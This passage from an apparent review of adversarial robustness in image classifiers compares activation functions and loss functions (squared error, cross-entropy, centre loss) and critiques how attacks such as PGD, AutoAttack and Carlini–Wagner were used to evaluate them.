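The fragile network has the smaller norm with ReLU (p = 1), but the robust network has the smaller norm with p = 3. A higher power also improves the margin of the network with one unit per cluster. With p = 1, small increases along the four negative centres add up directly. With p = 2, the network adds their squares, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading the perturbation over several clusters, and the shortest successful perturbation goes to the midpoint between two centres, 0.71 away.

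The norm comparison is only a guide, because training need not reach the solution with the smallest norm. Min and Vidal analyse the early stage of training, when all the weights are still tiny and mainly change direction. Each unit that supports the positive class then turns towards a weighted sum of the centres that activate it. The coefficients in this sum are positive for positive centres and negative for negative ones, and their sizes are proportional to the (p − 1)th power of the cosine between the unit and each centre. Suppose two positive centres activate a unit and have cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 with it. With p = 1, their coefficients are equal, so the unit turns towards their average. With p = 3, the coefficients are proportional to 0.36 and 0.09, a ratio of 4 to 1. The unit's current cosines have a ratio of only 2 to 1, so it turns towards the first centre.

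The proof of this preference covers only the early stage of training and training points exactly at the cluster centres. The margins are also proved, up to small corrections for noise: 1/√K for ReLU units that point along the class averages, and √2/2 for one unit per cluster with p of at least 2. The claim that full training ends at these two networks is a conjecture, which for the robust network assumes p of at least 3. Simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions support the conjecture for p = 1 and p = 3, but the initial weights had a standard deviation of only 10⁻⁷ and training lasted 200,000 passes through the data.

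This activation has a continuous derivative when p is at least 2, but smoothness alone does not explain its advantage. Tanh and softplus are also smooth, but they are almost linear near zero. If training started from similarly tiny weights, every unit's weight vector would at first turn towards the same line, whose direction is the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative centres. A linear classifier with this difference as its weight vector also has a margin of 1/√K.

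### Finer labels with the same activation

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved the ReLU half of Min and Vidal's conjecture in a slightly different setting. They fixed the outgoing weights and trained only the hidden layer, using ordinary gradient descent and cross-entropy. After a finite number of steps, each hidden unit's weights are close to a multiple of the sum of its class's cluster centres. If the input has d dimensions and there are k clusters whose centres have length √d, a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the predicted class of almost every test input. The proof assumes that d is at least of order k¹⁰, which for ten clusters means at least ten billion dimensions, ignoring the unknown constant.

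The second theorem covers a network that still uses ReLU but is trained to predict which cluster each input belongs to. The hidden units then learn separate centres. The two-class prediction is based on the total softmax probability of the positive clusters minus that of the negative clusters. This classifier withstands perturbations of order √d, which is the best possible order. The exponentials in softmax let the largest logit dominate, so small increases in many other logits have little effect.

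Using finer labels removes the fragility in these examples without changing the activation, which is the most serious objection to blaming ReLU for it. However, finer labels do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct another network that predicts every cluster correctly but is still easy to fool, so robustness also depends on which solution gradient descent finds.

They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, once with ten labels and once with the classes merged into two groups of five. On the two-group task, the network trained with ten labels was more accurate under L2 PGD. But they did not check this result with a stronger attack, and they combined the ten-label network's raw logits instead of its softmax probabilities. In the ideal cluster example with five clusters per class, adding raw logits would give a margin of only 0.41, compared with 0.32 for a network trained on two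 labels.

How far the cluster theorems apply to real images depends on whether each class contains many distinct clusters. If each class is a single cluster, a network with one unit per class also has one unit per cluster, and its margin is already 0.71. The theorems also assume two-layer networks and clusters so well separated that a linear classifier gets almost every input right.

### Even activations

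An activation s is even if s(−u) = s(u), as with u². Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) found in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* that this symmetry can matter more than smoothness. They studied two models trained with squared error on raw outputs and measured sensitivity as ‖x‖‖∇f(x)‖, the input norm times the gradient norm. If the output has size 1, the estimated distance to the boundary is the input norm divided by the sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 10, a perturbation of about 10% of the input norm should therefore reach the boundary.

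The first model has a fixed random hidden layer, and training changes only the output weights. Bombari and colleagues proved that for N training points, the sensitivity is at least of order N^(1/6), no matter how many hidden units the network has. The theorem requires a smooth activation whose average slope over standard normal inputs is not zero. This average is 0.61 for tanh and 0.5 for softplus, SiLU and GELU. It is also 0.5 for ReLU, but the theorem does not cover ReLU because it has a kink. For an even activation, the slopes at u and −u cancel, so the average is zero and the theorem does not apply.

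The second model is a two-layer network in the neural tangent kernel regime described earlier. For even activations, the sensitivity is at most of order √(Nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor, where p is now the number of parameters. It therefore stays bounded once p is somewhat larger than Nd, which is about 154 million for CIFAR-10. In simulations with synthetic data, the sensitivity for u² kept falling as the network grew, while for tanh it levelled off at a value about ten times as high.

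Besides the gradient, the activation also affects which functions a model can represent. Without biases, both models with an even activation give x and −x the same output, so neither can represent a rule as simple as a linear one. If such a model fits the training labels but gives outputs near zero on test inputs, its gradients can be small without its margins being large.

The lower bound for the first model is also of limited practical use. Its proof relies on noise in the labels, and with 50,000 training points, the bound's N^(1/6) factor is only about 6 and is multiplied by an unknown constant. The theorem requires N log³ N to be much smaller than d^1.5, but for CIFAR-10 the first quantity is about 63 million and the second about 170,000.

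### Curvature and the safe radius

The linear estimate of the margin can fail because the gradient changes between the input and the boundary. A bound on the second derivative limits how much it can change. Let the correct class lead another class by "gap" at the input x, let G be the norm of the lead's gradient there, and let L be the largest second derivative of the lead in any direction at any nearby point. Moving a distance r can lower the lead by at most Gr because of the initial slope. Since the slope can steepen by at most L per unit of distance, the curvature can contribute at most another Lr²/2. The prediction therefore cannot change to the other class before

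gap = G r + L r²/2,

and solving this equation for r gives

r = 2 gap / (G + √(G² + 2L gap)).

The smallest such r over all the other classes is a lower bound on the margin. For a gap of 1 and a gradient norm of 1, the bound falls as L rises:

| Bound on the second derivative, L | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe radius, r | 1 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.36 |

Unlike the linear estimate, this bound works even when the gradient at the input is nearly zero. In the earlier example with a lead of tanh(5u), the linear estimate was about 1,100 and the true margin was 1. The second derivative of tanh(5u) is at most 19.2, so the bound gives a safe radius of 0.32, which is correctly below the true margin.

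A network with higher curvature (a larger L) has a weaker guarantee but not necessarily a smaller margin, because the second derivative can also flatten the slope on the way to the boundary. For example, the lead 1 − r + r² has a gap of 1, a slope of −1 and a second derivative of 2, but it never reaches zero.

| Activation | Largest absolute second derivative |
|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.5 |
| Tanh | 0.77 |
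| GELU | 0.80 |
| Softplus with sharpness α | α/4 |
| ReLU | No finite bound, because of the kink |

ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1. A guarantee that ignores this jump can be false. Suppose the lead is 1 − 10 max(0, u − 0.1). At u = 0 the lead is 1 and its slope and second derivative are zero, so the formula would allow any distance. But the slope changes to −10 at u = 0.1, and the prediction flips at u = 0.2. A correct guarantee must bound the gradient throughout a region, as Hein and Andriushchenko do, or track which units switch on or off.

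The lack of a finite L does not make the ReLU network more fragile. If softplus replaces ReLU in this example, the boundary approaches the same point, u = 0.2, as the sharpness α grows. But L grows without limit, so the guaranteed safe radius shrinks to zero even though the margin barely changes.

L also depends on the weights. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ a_j s(w_j·x), L is at most the largest |s″| multiplied by Σ |a_j|‖w_j‖², so doubling all the hidden weights quadruples this bound. A softplus with sharpness α is equivalent to an ordinary softplus with its incoming weights multiplied by α and its outgoing weights divided by α. Networks with different sharpness values can therefore represent the same functions, with the same margins. The sharpness can affect which function training finds, but it does not limit the curvature of the trained network.

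### A theory of the best peak curvature

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, argue that an activation can have too little curvature as well as too much. In adversarially trained networks, they found the highest robust accuracy when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. Their theory concerns the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, not the input.

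For one hidden layer, a single output f, a target y and half the squared error as the loss, consider the weight from input x_j to hidden unit i. Let z_i be the unit's input and a_i its outgoing weight. The second derivative of the loss with respect to this weight is

(a_i s′(z_i) x_j)² + (f − y) a_i s″(z_i) x_j².

The second term is proportional to both the activation's second derivative, s″, and the prediction error. Yu and colleagues derive a similar formula for deeper networks. They argue that a large s″ makes the loss sharply curved around the trained weights, and cite earlier work that links such sharp minima to poor robustness on new data. They explain the lower end of the range by arguing that an activation with too little curvature is almost linear over the inputs it receives, which limits what the network can learn.

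The derivation supports only part of this argument. If the network fits the target exactly, f − y is zero and the term with s″ disappears. Yu and colleagues respond that errors remain large during much of adversarial training, but they measured the curvature of the loss in naturally trained networks. This curvature was lowest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. The formula does not predict that minimum, because no term in it raises the curvature when s″ is small.

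Their formula for deeper networks also contains an error. If several paths connect two hidden units, it adds the squares of the paths' contributions instead of squaring the sum of the contributions. The error affects only networks with three or more hidden layers, and the second derivative s″ still enters linearly.

The safe radius does not support the proposed range either. It depends on the curvature with respect to the input and, with the weights and everything else fixed, is largest when s″ is smallest. The proposed range of 4 to 10 is far above the values for tanh, SiLU and GELU. A softplus in this range has a sharpness of 16 to 40 and never differs from ReLU by more than 0.04. The reported optimum comes from L-infinity experiments with a single training run per setting. If it is real, it is probably due to how these activations train.

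### Bounded activations

A tanh unit's output always lies between −1 and 1, so no perturbation can change it by more than 2. ReLU outputs have no such limit. *Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer* argues from this difference that, with ReLU in the last feature layer, training can keep lowering cross-entropy just by lengthening the feature vector. With tanh and P features, the vector's length cannot exceed √P, so lowering the loss further requires better feature directions.

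The argument also needs a limit on the final layer's weights, because larger weights increase the logits just as longer features do. The method therefore adds a penalty that pulls the weight vectors towards a fixed length and equal angles between them. With the length of 0.1 used in the experiments, ten classes, 512 features and no biases, the gap between two logits could not exceed about 3.4.

Even with this limit, the argument concerns only angles between feature vectors. The distance the input must move to turn a feature vector depends on all the earlier layers. The limit may also make attacks harder without moving the decision boundary, because a feature vector can approach the maximum length only if nearly all its tanh features saturate, and saturation shrinks the gradients that attacks use.

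An activation with bounded output can still change rapidly. The function tanh(cu) stays between −1 and 1, but it rises from −0.96 to 0.96 as u increases by only 4/c, which is 0.04 when c = 100. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, but the incoming weight c multiplies it. Bounding the output also bounds the logit gap, so the ratio between the gap and its gradient doesn't necessarily improve.

### The tent activation

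Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, propose an activation that returns to zero for large inputs of either sign:

s(u) = max(0, δ − |u|).

The tent activation, max(0, δ − |u|), peaks at δ when u = 0 and is zero once |u| reaches δ, where δ is learned during training. "Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations" argues that attacks succeed by pushing hidden units far outside the range they had on the training data, where ReLU responds more and more strongly. The paper defines "open space" as the region farther than a chosen distance from every training value, and measures an activation's risk by the area under its positive part there. This area is infinite for ReLU and also for tanh, which stays near 1 instead of returning to zero. The tent's risk is finite because the whole area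 under it is only δ².

Rozsa and Boult acknowledge that finite weights and inputs limit how far any unit's input can go, so the infinite area never matters in practice, but they argue that the limit for an ordinary activation can still be very large. However, a small perturbation may move a unit's input only slightly, and then the area far away does not affect the margin. Near zero, a tent has slopes of 1 and −1, as steep as ReLU's, and larger incoming weights make it respond faster, as they do for tanh.

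Using tents was not enough in the experiments. On MNIST, the networks became robust to PGD only when an additional penalty made δ small, which creates a risk of gradient masking. Each tent follows batch normalization, which rescales a unit's inputs to a standard spread. If these inputs are roughly standard normal, about 68% of them fall inside a tent with δ = 1, but only 4% fall inside one with δ = 0.05, the smallest value the method allows. Outside the tent, both the output and the slope are zero, so with a small δ most units would pass no gradient to an attack. For the MNIST network with the best overall results, adversarial examples made on a ReLU network reduced accuracy to 84%, while direct PGD reduced it only to 88%. It is a warning sign of gradient masking when transferred examples are more effective than a direct attack.

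## Experiments that change the loss

Researchers have trained networks with different losses and attacked them, because the theorems do not establish which loss gives a trained network larger margins. Under common attacks, networks trained with squared error or similar losses usually appear much more robust than those trained with cross-entropy. Stronger attacks remove most of this advantage, but a small part often remains.

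### Boundaries in two dimensions

With two-dimensional data, one can see a classifier's margins by plotting its decision boundary, without running an attack. Nar and Sastry trained their small two-layer network on two-dimensional data in which one class formed a single cluster and the other formed several. From each of six random starting points, they trained the network once with each loss and kept everything else the same. Squared error gave visibly wider margins all six times.

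Hu and colleagues found something similar with two spirals, using 200 training points and a network with two hidden layers of 500 ReLU units. Squared error gave a smoother boundary and, in almost every example, a wider margin. However, they also penalized the squared weights and tuned the penalty's strength separately for each loss, choosing 0.1 for squared error and 0.01 for cross-entropy. Cross-entropy did better with its penalty than without it, so squared error's stronger penalty may explain part of the difference.

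Both comparisons rely on looking at plots. The cross-entropy plots also depend on when training stopped, because the boundary can take a very large number of steps to approach its final position.

### Planes and horses

Nar and Sastry did not find the same advantage on photographs. They trained a four-layer network with leaky ReLU to distinguish planes from horses in CIFAR-10, once with each loss, and attacked it with PGD. Neither loss gave large margins on test images.

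Perturbing the input to every layer during training worked better. The loss was still squared error, and each training step perturbed the inputs in the two directions that raised and lowered the output the most. The largest perturbations tried gave the largest test margins, even though they kept the training error from reaching zero. Perturbing only the images increased the margins of the training images but not those of the test images.

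Nar and colleagues reported a much better result on the same two classes with a different loss. Their loss takes one image x from the first class and one image x′ from the second, and compares the network's outputs:

(f(x) − f(x′) − 1)².

Clean test accuracy was 94.65% with this loss and 93.65% with cross-entropy. The network trained on pairs kept much higher accuracy under PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. It still classified most PGD-attacked test images correctly at perturbation sizes that defeated the cross-entropy network. Its accuracy was also nearly the same on attacked training and test images, which is unusual. The results appear only as curves, for one architecture and one pair of classes.

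When Nar and colleagues applied a logistic loss to the same differences, the margins in input space stayed small, so using pairs was not enough by itself. They suggest that squared error helps because it tends to produce a smaller Lipschitz constant.

But ordinary squared error has almost the same perfect solutions as the loss on pairs. If f(x) − f(x′) equals 1 for every pair, all images of the first class must have the same output, and all images of the second class an output exactly 1 lower. Ordinary squared error with targets of 1 and 0 requires this too, and also fixes the two values. So it is surprising that one loss gave large test margins and the other did not. Training may reach different solutions, or the two sets of experiments may differ in some other way. A direct comparison of the two losses on the same network, with stronger attacks, would help settle this.

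### All classes, with stronger attacks

Hu and colleagues ran the most informative comparison of the two standard losses. They trained four pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and repeated each training run five times. They always applied squared error to raw outputs, with simplex targets. The table gives the fractions of predictions flipped by changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, including the ResNet-18 result mentioned earlier.

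| Dataset and network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, squared error | AutoAttack, cross-entropy | AutoAttack, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.7% | 67.9% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 98.9% | 60.6% | 99.6% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 97.1% | 82.6% | 98.8% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 98.9% | 91.9% | 99.5% | 96.6% |

Squared error lowers the flipped fraction by 7 to 38 percentage points under PGD, but by only 1 to 5 points under AutoAttack. The reduction under AutoAttack appears in all four pairs and is larger than the variation between runs, so squared error probably does help a little at this perturbation size. At 4/255, AutoAttack flips at least 99.8% of the images for every network, which leaves almost no difference to measure.

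One of the four comparisons changes more than the loss. Hu and colleagues chose between two training settings for each network, and for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 they used a learning rate of 0.1 with squared error and 0.01 with cross-entropy, as well as different batch sizes. According to Nar and Sastry's theorem, a larger learning rate can itself limit the Lipschitz constant of a network trained with squared error.

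### Why PGD misses so many images

Maximizing squared error is a poor attack, as explained earlier, and Hu and colleagues avoided it. They first converted the network's output f into estimated class probabilities,

p̂_k = ((K − 1) f·v_k + 1) / K,

where v_k is the target vector for class k and K is the number of classes. These estimates always sum to 1, but they can be negative or greater than 1. With ten classes, doubling a perfect output raises the correct class's estimate from 1 to 1.9 and lowers each of the others from 0 to −0.1.

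They also tried an attack that changes the angle between the output and the correct target, which worked much better than maximizing squared error. In most cases, however, PGD worked best when it treated the estimates p̂_k as logits and maximized cross-entropy. They used this version for the results in the table.

Softmax saturation cannot explain why this attack still missed so many images, because a perfectly fitted image has a softmax probability of only 0.23, as calculated earlier. A more likely problem is that cross-entropy does not concentrate on one wrong class. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a simple example with three linear logits:

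- class 1: −x₂
- class 2: −x₁
- class 3: x₁

At the point (0, −1), the logits are 1, 0 and 0, and class 1 is correct. The point's margin is 0.71, so an attacker who may move it by an L2 distance of 0.8 can change the prediction. The move that maximizes cross-entropy is (0, 0.8), which lowers the logit of class 1 to 0.2 and leaves the others at 0, so the prediction does not change. The move (0.57, 0.57) has almost the same length but gives logits of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the prediction changes to class 3.

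Maximizing cross-entropy misses this flip because raising class 3's logit lowers class 2's by the same amount, and the loss depends on both. If we multiply all the logits by ten, the class with the larger logit dominates the sum, and maximizing cross-entropy finds a flip.

The squared-error networks have small logits, so they are vulnerable to the same failure. At a perfectly fitted image, softmax gives each of the nine wrong classes a weight of 0.085. Since the estimates p̂_k sum to 1, their gradients sum to zero, and the cross-entropy gradient reduces to −0.85 times the gradient of the correct class's estimate. The attack therefore starts by lowering that estimate without targeting any particular wrong class. Even when the estimate for one wrong class reaches 0.4 and those for the others remain at 0, its weight is only about 1.5 times theirs.

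AutoAttack may do so much better because it includes attacks that aim at one wrong class at a time. If so, the problem is specific to networks with more than two classes and would not affect the pair experiment with planes and horses. Saturation is also unlikely to affect that experiment, because the outputs for the two classes are only about 1 apart. These are reasons to take the experiment's result seriously, although other kinds of gradient masking are possible.

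### Squared error with longer targets

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, propose the Max-Mahalanobis center loss. It fixes one centre μ_k for each class before training and then minimizes

½ ‖z − μ_y‖²,

where z is the network's feature vector and y is the correct class. The network predicts the class with the nearest centre. All centres have the same length, which is 10 in the experiments, and they point as far away from each other as possible.

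This loss is nearly the same as Hu and colleagues' loss. If z has at least nine entries, ten such centres are simplex targets multiplied by 10. Writing z as 10f turns the loss into 50 times the squared error between f and a simplex target of length 1. The two losses therefore have the same perfect solutions apart from scale.

Pang and colleagues give a different reason for using the center loss. It pulls the features of each class together, whereas with cross-entropy the features can keep spreading out as the loss falls. They argue that pulling the features together gives the network more training examples near each feature vector, which should make robust learning easier. Like the low-rank argument discussed earlier, this one doesn't explain how a property of the features carries over to the inputs.

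For a ResNet-32 trained naturally on CIFAR-10, the reported clean accuracy was 92.9% with cross-entropy and 92.7% with the center loss. Under 50 steps of untargeted PGD, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, accuracy fell to 3.6% with cross-entropy and 24.8% with the center loss. It fell to 18.4% when the center loss used randomly placed centers instead of evenly spread ones.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports a much stronger attack on this defence. If one uses minus the squared distance to each centre as a logit, the correct class has a logit near 0 and every other class has one near −200. This matches the geometry, since two centres of length 10 at an angle of 96 degrees have a squared distance of 222. With a logit gap that large, softmax saturates and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Dividing the logits by a large constant reduced accuracy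 from 24% to only 18%, so saturation was not the only obstacle. The successful attack moved the feature vector towards each wrong centre in turn, by minimizing

‖z − μ_i‖².

With changes of up to 0.031 per pixel (about 8/255), this left less than 0.5% accuracy.

Pang and colleagues adapted PGD to their loss, so *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* is not quite right to state that the original evaluation included no adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence. Their untargeted version moved the features away from the correct centre, which has the same weakness as maximizing squared error. Their targeted version minimized the distance to a wrong centre, as the successful attack did, but accuracy was still 26.6% after 50 steps. They apparently tried only one wrong class per image.

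They also checked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the outputs at many random nearby points. Using more points per estimate made the attack stronger:

| Random points per gradient estimate | Accuracy under untargeted SPSA |
|---|---|
| 128 | 57% |
| 4,096 | 41% |
| 8,192 | 37% |

Pang and colleagues took this as a sign that SPSA was converging to the PGD result, and therefore that the robustness was real. But accuracy was still falling at the largest setting, and the later attack showed that both estimates were far from the true value. They could still agree with each other because two weak attacks can fail on the same images.

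Croce and Hein tested a naturally trained network by Pang and colleagues at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 93.52%, and it shows how much the choice of attack can matter:

| Attack | Accuracy left | Flipped fraction found |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 89.48% | 4% |
| Square Attack, without gradients | 35.82% | 62% |
| PGD with the logit ratio | 0.00% | 100% |

The accuracy previously reported for this network was 31.4%. A cross-entropy attack can thus fail on squared-error networks for two opposite reasons, neither of which depends on the position of the decision boundary. With targets of length 1, the logits are so close together that the attack pushes toward all the wrong classes at once, and with targets of length 10, they are so far apart that softmax saturates.

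### Squared error after softmax or tanh

Saito and Roy tested squared error on outputs that had passed through softmax or tanh. All three of their DenseNets were about 93% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. The table shows their accuracy under several attacks, with perturbation limits given per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Softmax, cross-entropy | Softmax, squared error | Tanh and codewords, squared error |
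|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit 0.02 | 30.1% | 79.0% | 92.3% |
| PGD, limit 0.08 | 4.1% | 66.8% | 87.7% |
| Basic iterative method, limit 0.05 | 5.3% | 42.4% | 63.4% |
| Fast gradient sign method, limit 0.05 | 29.1% | 72.9% | 69.9% |
| DeepFool, 10 iterations | 15.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% |
| DeepFool, 40 iterations | 3.1% | 6.1% | 58.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2, c = 0.01 | 2.2% | 7.8% | 58.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2, c = 10 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 58.5% |

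PGD at 0.02 appears to flip 68% of predictions for cross-entropy, 15% for squared error on softmax outputs, and less than 1% for the tanh network. Several other results show that these differences are misleading.

The gradient-based attacks with a pixel limit used cross-entropy against the cross-entropy network and squared error against the other two, so the comparison changed the attack as well as the network. Squared error on softmax outputs has extremely small gradients at confidently classified images, as the earlier calculation showed, so PGD would probably work poorly with it.

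The basic iterative method gives direct evidence that PGD failed. This attack resembles PGD but starts at the original image instead of a random point. In these experiments it took 10 steps of 0.05, while PGD took 40 steps of 0.01. At a limit of 0.05, the basic iterative method left the tanh network with 63.4% accuracy. PGD left it with 87.7% at a limit of 0.08, even though every perturbation that succeeded at the smaller limit was still allowed. The same happened with squared error on softmax outputs, where the basic iterative method left 42.4% accuracy and PGD left 66.8%. Against the tanh network, even a single step at 0.05 lowered accuracy more than 40 steps of PGD at 0.08.

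The Carlini–Wagner attack, which does not limit the perturbation's size, reduced both softmax networks to almost zero accuracy, so squared error did not eliminate adversarial examples. Saito and Roy do not report how large the successful perturbations were, so the 2.2% and 3.9% figures do not show whether the two networks had similar margins.

The tanh network stayed at about 58% under both DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, even as attack effort increased. For attacks with no size limit, this plateau is one of the warning signs described earlier. The standard Carlini–Wagner attack assumes that the largest output determines the predicted class, but the tanh network predicts the class whose codeword is nearest to its output vector, so the attack targeted the wrong quantity.

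The failure was most extreme on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed the tanh network's predictions for essentially none of the images, even with no limit on the perturbation size. The basic iterative method changed the predictions for 75% of them while altering each pixel by at most 0.05, which limits the L2 distance to 1.4 for these 784-pixel images.

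Saito and Roy then adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack by replacing logit differences with distances to the codewords. This raised the rate at which the attack made the network predict a particular wrong class from 36.8% to 85.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.6% to 71.5% on MNIST. Attacks on the cross-entropy network always succeeded. Saito and Roy regard the remaining difference between the networks as a sign of greater robustness, but the adapted attack also has no limit on perturbation size, so its failures mean only that the search was incomplete.

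Saito and Roy also tested the other networks on Carlini–Wagner examples made on the cross-entropy network. The tanh network's accuracy fell to 61%, almost as low as under the direct attack, so about a third of the images it had classified correctly were misclassified without any use of its gradients. The accuracy of the softmax network trained with squared error fell to 48%.

Another defence with codewords had a similar weakness. Verma and Swami trained a group of networks whose outputs, after a sigmoid, formed a binary codeword for each class. They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.031. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that removing the final sigmoid and attacking the logits directly cut accuracy to below 20%. Aiming the attack at every wrong class from several random starts cut it to below 5%.

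The two softmax networks differ only in their loss. The tanh network differs in other ways too, so even a perfect attack on it would not isolate the effect of squared error. Repeating the softmax comparison with AutoAttack would therefore be much more informative than adding attacks on the tanh network.

### What the results imply for L2 distances

An attack that changes each pixel by at most 2/255 stays within an L2 distance of 0.43. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that Hu and colleagues trained, the AutoAttack results therefore imply an L2 flipped fraction at 0.43 of at least 97.1% with cross-entropy and at least 95.7% with squared error. Because the cross-entropy fraction cannot exceed 100%, squared error can lower it by at most 4.3 percentage points at this distance. For the other three pairs, the largest possible reduction is between 3.4 and 5.7 points.

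The difference could be larger for smaller perturbations. If every margin were 0.1 with one loss and 0.2 with the other, perturbations of size 0.43 would still flip all the images with either loss.

Pang and colleagues provide some evidence about this range by measuring the average L2 size of the perturbations the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to produce any wrong class. The table includes another loss that uses the same fixed centres but applies cross-entropy to the distances.

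| CIFAR-10, natural training | Average L2 perturbation |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.07 |
| Cross-entropy with fixed centres | 0.10 |
| Max-Mahalanobis center loss | 0.17 |

On CIFAR-100, the perturbations found by the Carlini–Wagner attack had an average size of 0.047 with cross-entropy and 0.085 with the center loss. If the attack came equally close to the shortest perturbation for each network, the center loss nearly doubled the average margin. But an attack can only overestimate a margin, and PGD was much less effective against the center-loss network than it should have been. The Carlini–Wagner attack may also have been less effective against that network, in which case the true difference is smaller.

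The later attacks show that the network is not robust in the sense its designers intended, but the loss may still have lengthened its L2 margins. A limit of 8/255 allows L2 distances of up to 1.74, about ten times the average perturbation measured here. A network whose margins were all 0.17 would probably still misclassify nearly every image when attacked at that limit.

These averages also give a lower bound on the flipped fraction. If margins average at most 0.17, at most 34% of the images can have a margin above 0.5, because a larger share would raise the average above 0.17. The flipped fraction at 0.5 is therefore at least 66% with the center loss and at least 86% with cross-entropy, assuming the attack succeeded on every image. Because these are lower bounds, the difference between them is not an estimate of the improvement.

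Tests with random noise provide evidence that does not depend on gradients. Pang and colleagues found that adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each pixel reduced accuracy to 52.0% with cross-entropy and 69.3% with the center loss, so the loss seems to have moved the boundary in at least some directions. Hu and colleagues found smaller differences. At a standard deviation of 0.1, their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 had 90.03% accuracy with cross-entropy and 90.07% with squared error, although the Wide ResNets gained up to about 5 points from squared error at some noise levels. The absolute accuracies in the two studies differ so much that the groups probably scaled the noise differently. A classifier can also withstand random noise much more easily than the worst perturbation of the same size.

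### Changing the loss in adversarial training

Squared error may also help when training includes adversarial examples. Hu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using PGD examples with perturbations of up to 8/255 and 3 or 7 attack steps per image, then tested it with AutoAttack at the same limit.

| Loss and attack steps in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Flipped fraction |
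|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 3 steps | 86.87% | 37.08% | 57.3% |
| Squared error, 3 steps | 87.31% | 40.46% | 53.7% |
| Cross-entropy, 7 steps | 84.50% | 41.88% | 50.4% |
| Squared error, 7 steps | 84.52% | 44.76% | 47.0% |

Squared error lowered the flipped fraction by 3 to 4 points at almost the same clean accuracy. Increasing the number of training attack steps from 3 to 7 lowered the flipped fraction by about 7 points with either loss, but also reduced clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

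The improvement may come from the training examples rather than from squared error. The cross-entropy networks trained on ordinary PGD examples, while the squared-error networks trained on examples from the attack that changes the angle between the output and its target. This difference could easily change robustness by a few points. Hu and colleagues also do not report how much the results of this comparison vary between runs.

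The apparent benefit of the center loss again depends on the attack. Pang and colleagues adversarially trained networks at a perturbation limit of 8/255 in two ways, one of which used an attack aimed at a particular wrong class. Networks trained that way kept 47.8% accuracy with cross-entropy and 53.5% with the center loss under untargeted PGD at 8/255. When the PGD limit doubled to 16/255, accuracy fell to 16.0% with cross-entropy but only to 45.1% with the center loss. Such a small drop suggests that the attack was failing at the larger limit.

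When the training attack aimed at any wrong class, the difference at 8/255 was much smaller, with 53.9% for cross-entropy and 55.0% for the center loss. The center loss raised the average Carlini–Wagner L2 perturbation only from 0.68 to 0.73. Switching from natural to adversarial training had a far greater effect, raising the average from 0.07 to 0.68 with cross-entropy.

Croce and Hein tested a network that Pang and colleagues had adversarially trained with the center loss, and whose reported robust accuracy was 55.0%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.48%, slightly below the 44.04% of a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with cross-entropy. The cross-entropy network also had a higher clean accuracy, 87.14% compared with 80.89%, so AutoAttack flipped a larger share of its correct predictions, 49% compared with 46%. Since the two networks differ in more than the loss, neither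 comparison shows how much the center loss contributed.

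## Experiments that change the activation

Researchers have rarely changed the activation of a naturally trained network and then attacked it with strong methods. Most activation experiments use adversarial training. In those experiments, some smooth activations do a few percentage points better than ReLU, while tanh does worse. The two kinds of training need separate treatment because in adversarial training the activation also affects the attack that creates the training examples. Except where noted, the experiments below change the hidden activations and limit how much each input value can change (the L-infinity norm).

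### The missing comparison of loss and activation

The most direct experiment would train the same small network four times, once for each combination of hidden activation (ReLU or tanh) and loss (cross-entropy or squared error on raw outputs). It would report the share of test inputs whose predicted class changes under a perturbation of a given L2 size. No published study appears to have done this. Saito and Roy came closest, but they used tanh at the output and also gave their tanh network different targets.

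Such an experiment would show whether the two choices interact. Let F be the flipped fraction of each network. The interaction is

[F(tanh, squared error) − F(ReLU, squared error)] − [F(tanh, cross-entropy) − F(ReLU, cross-entropy)].

The interaction between loss and activation is zero if switching from ReLU to tanh has the same effect under both losses. If it is far from zero, the effect of changing both cannot be predicted by adding the effects of changing each one alone.

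The loss and the activation may interact. On data that the network can fit perfectly, cross-entropy keeps increasing the weights, which could push hidden tanh units further into saturation. Squared error can reach its minimum at finite weights, and active ReLU units do not saturate. Gradient-based attacks might therefore fail most often on the network with tanh and cross-entropy, even if all four networks had the same margins. The experiment would need at least one attack that does not use the tested network's gradients, such as trying each network's adversarial examples on the other three.

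### Natural training on network traffic

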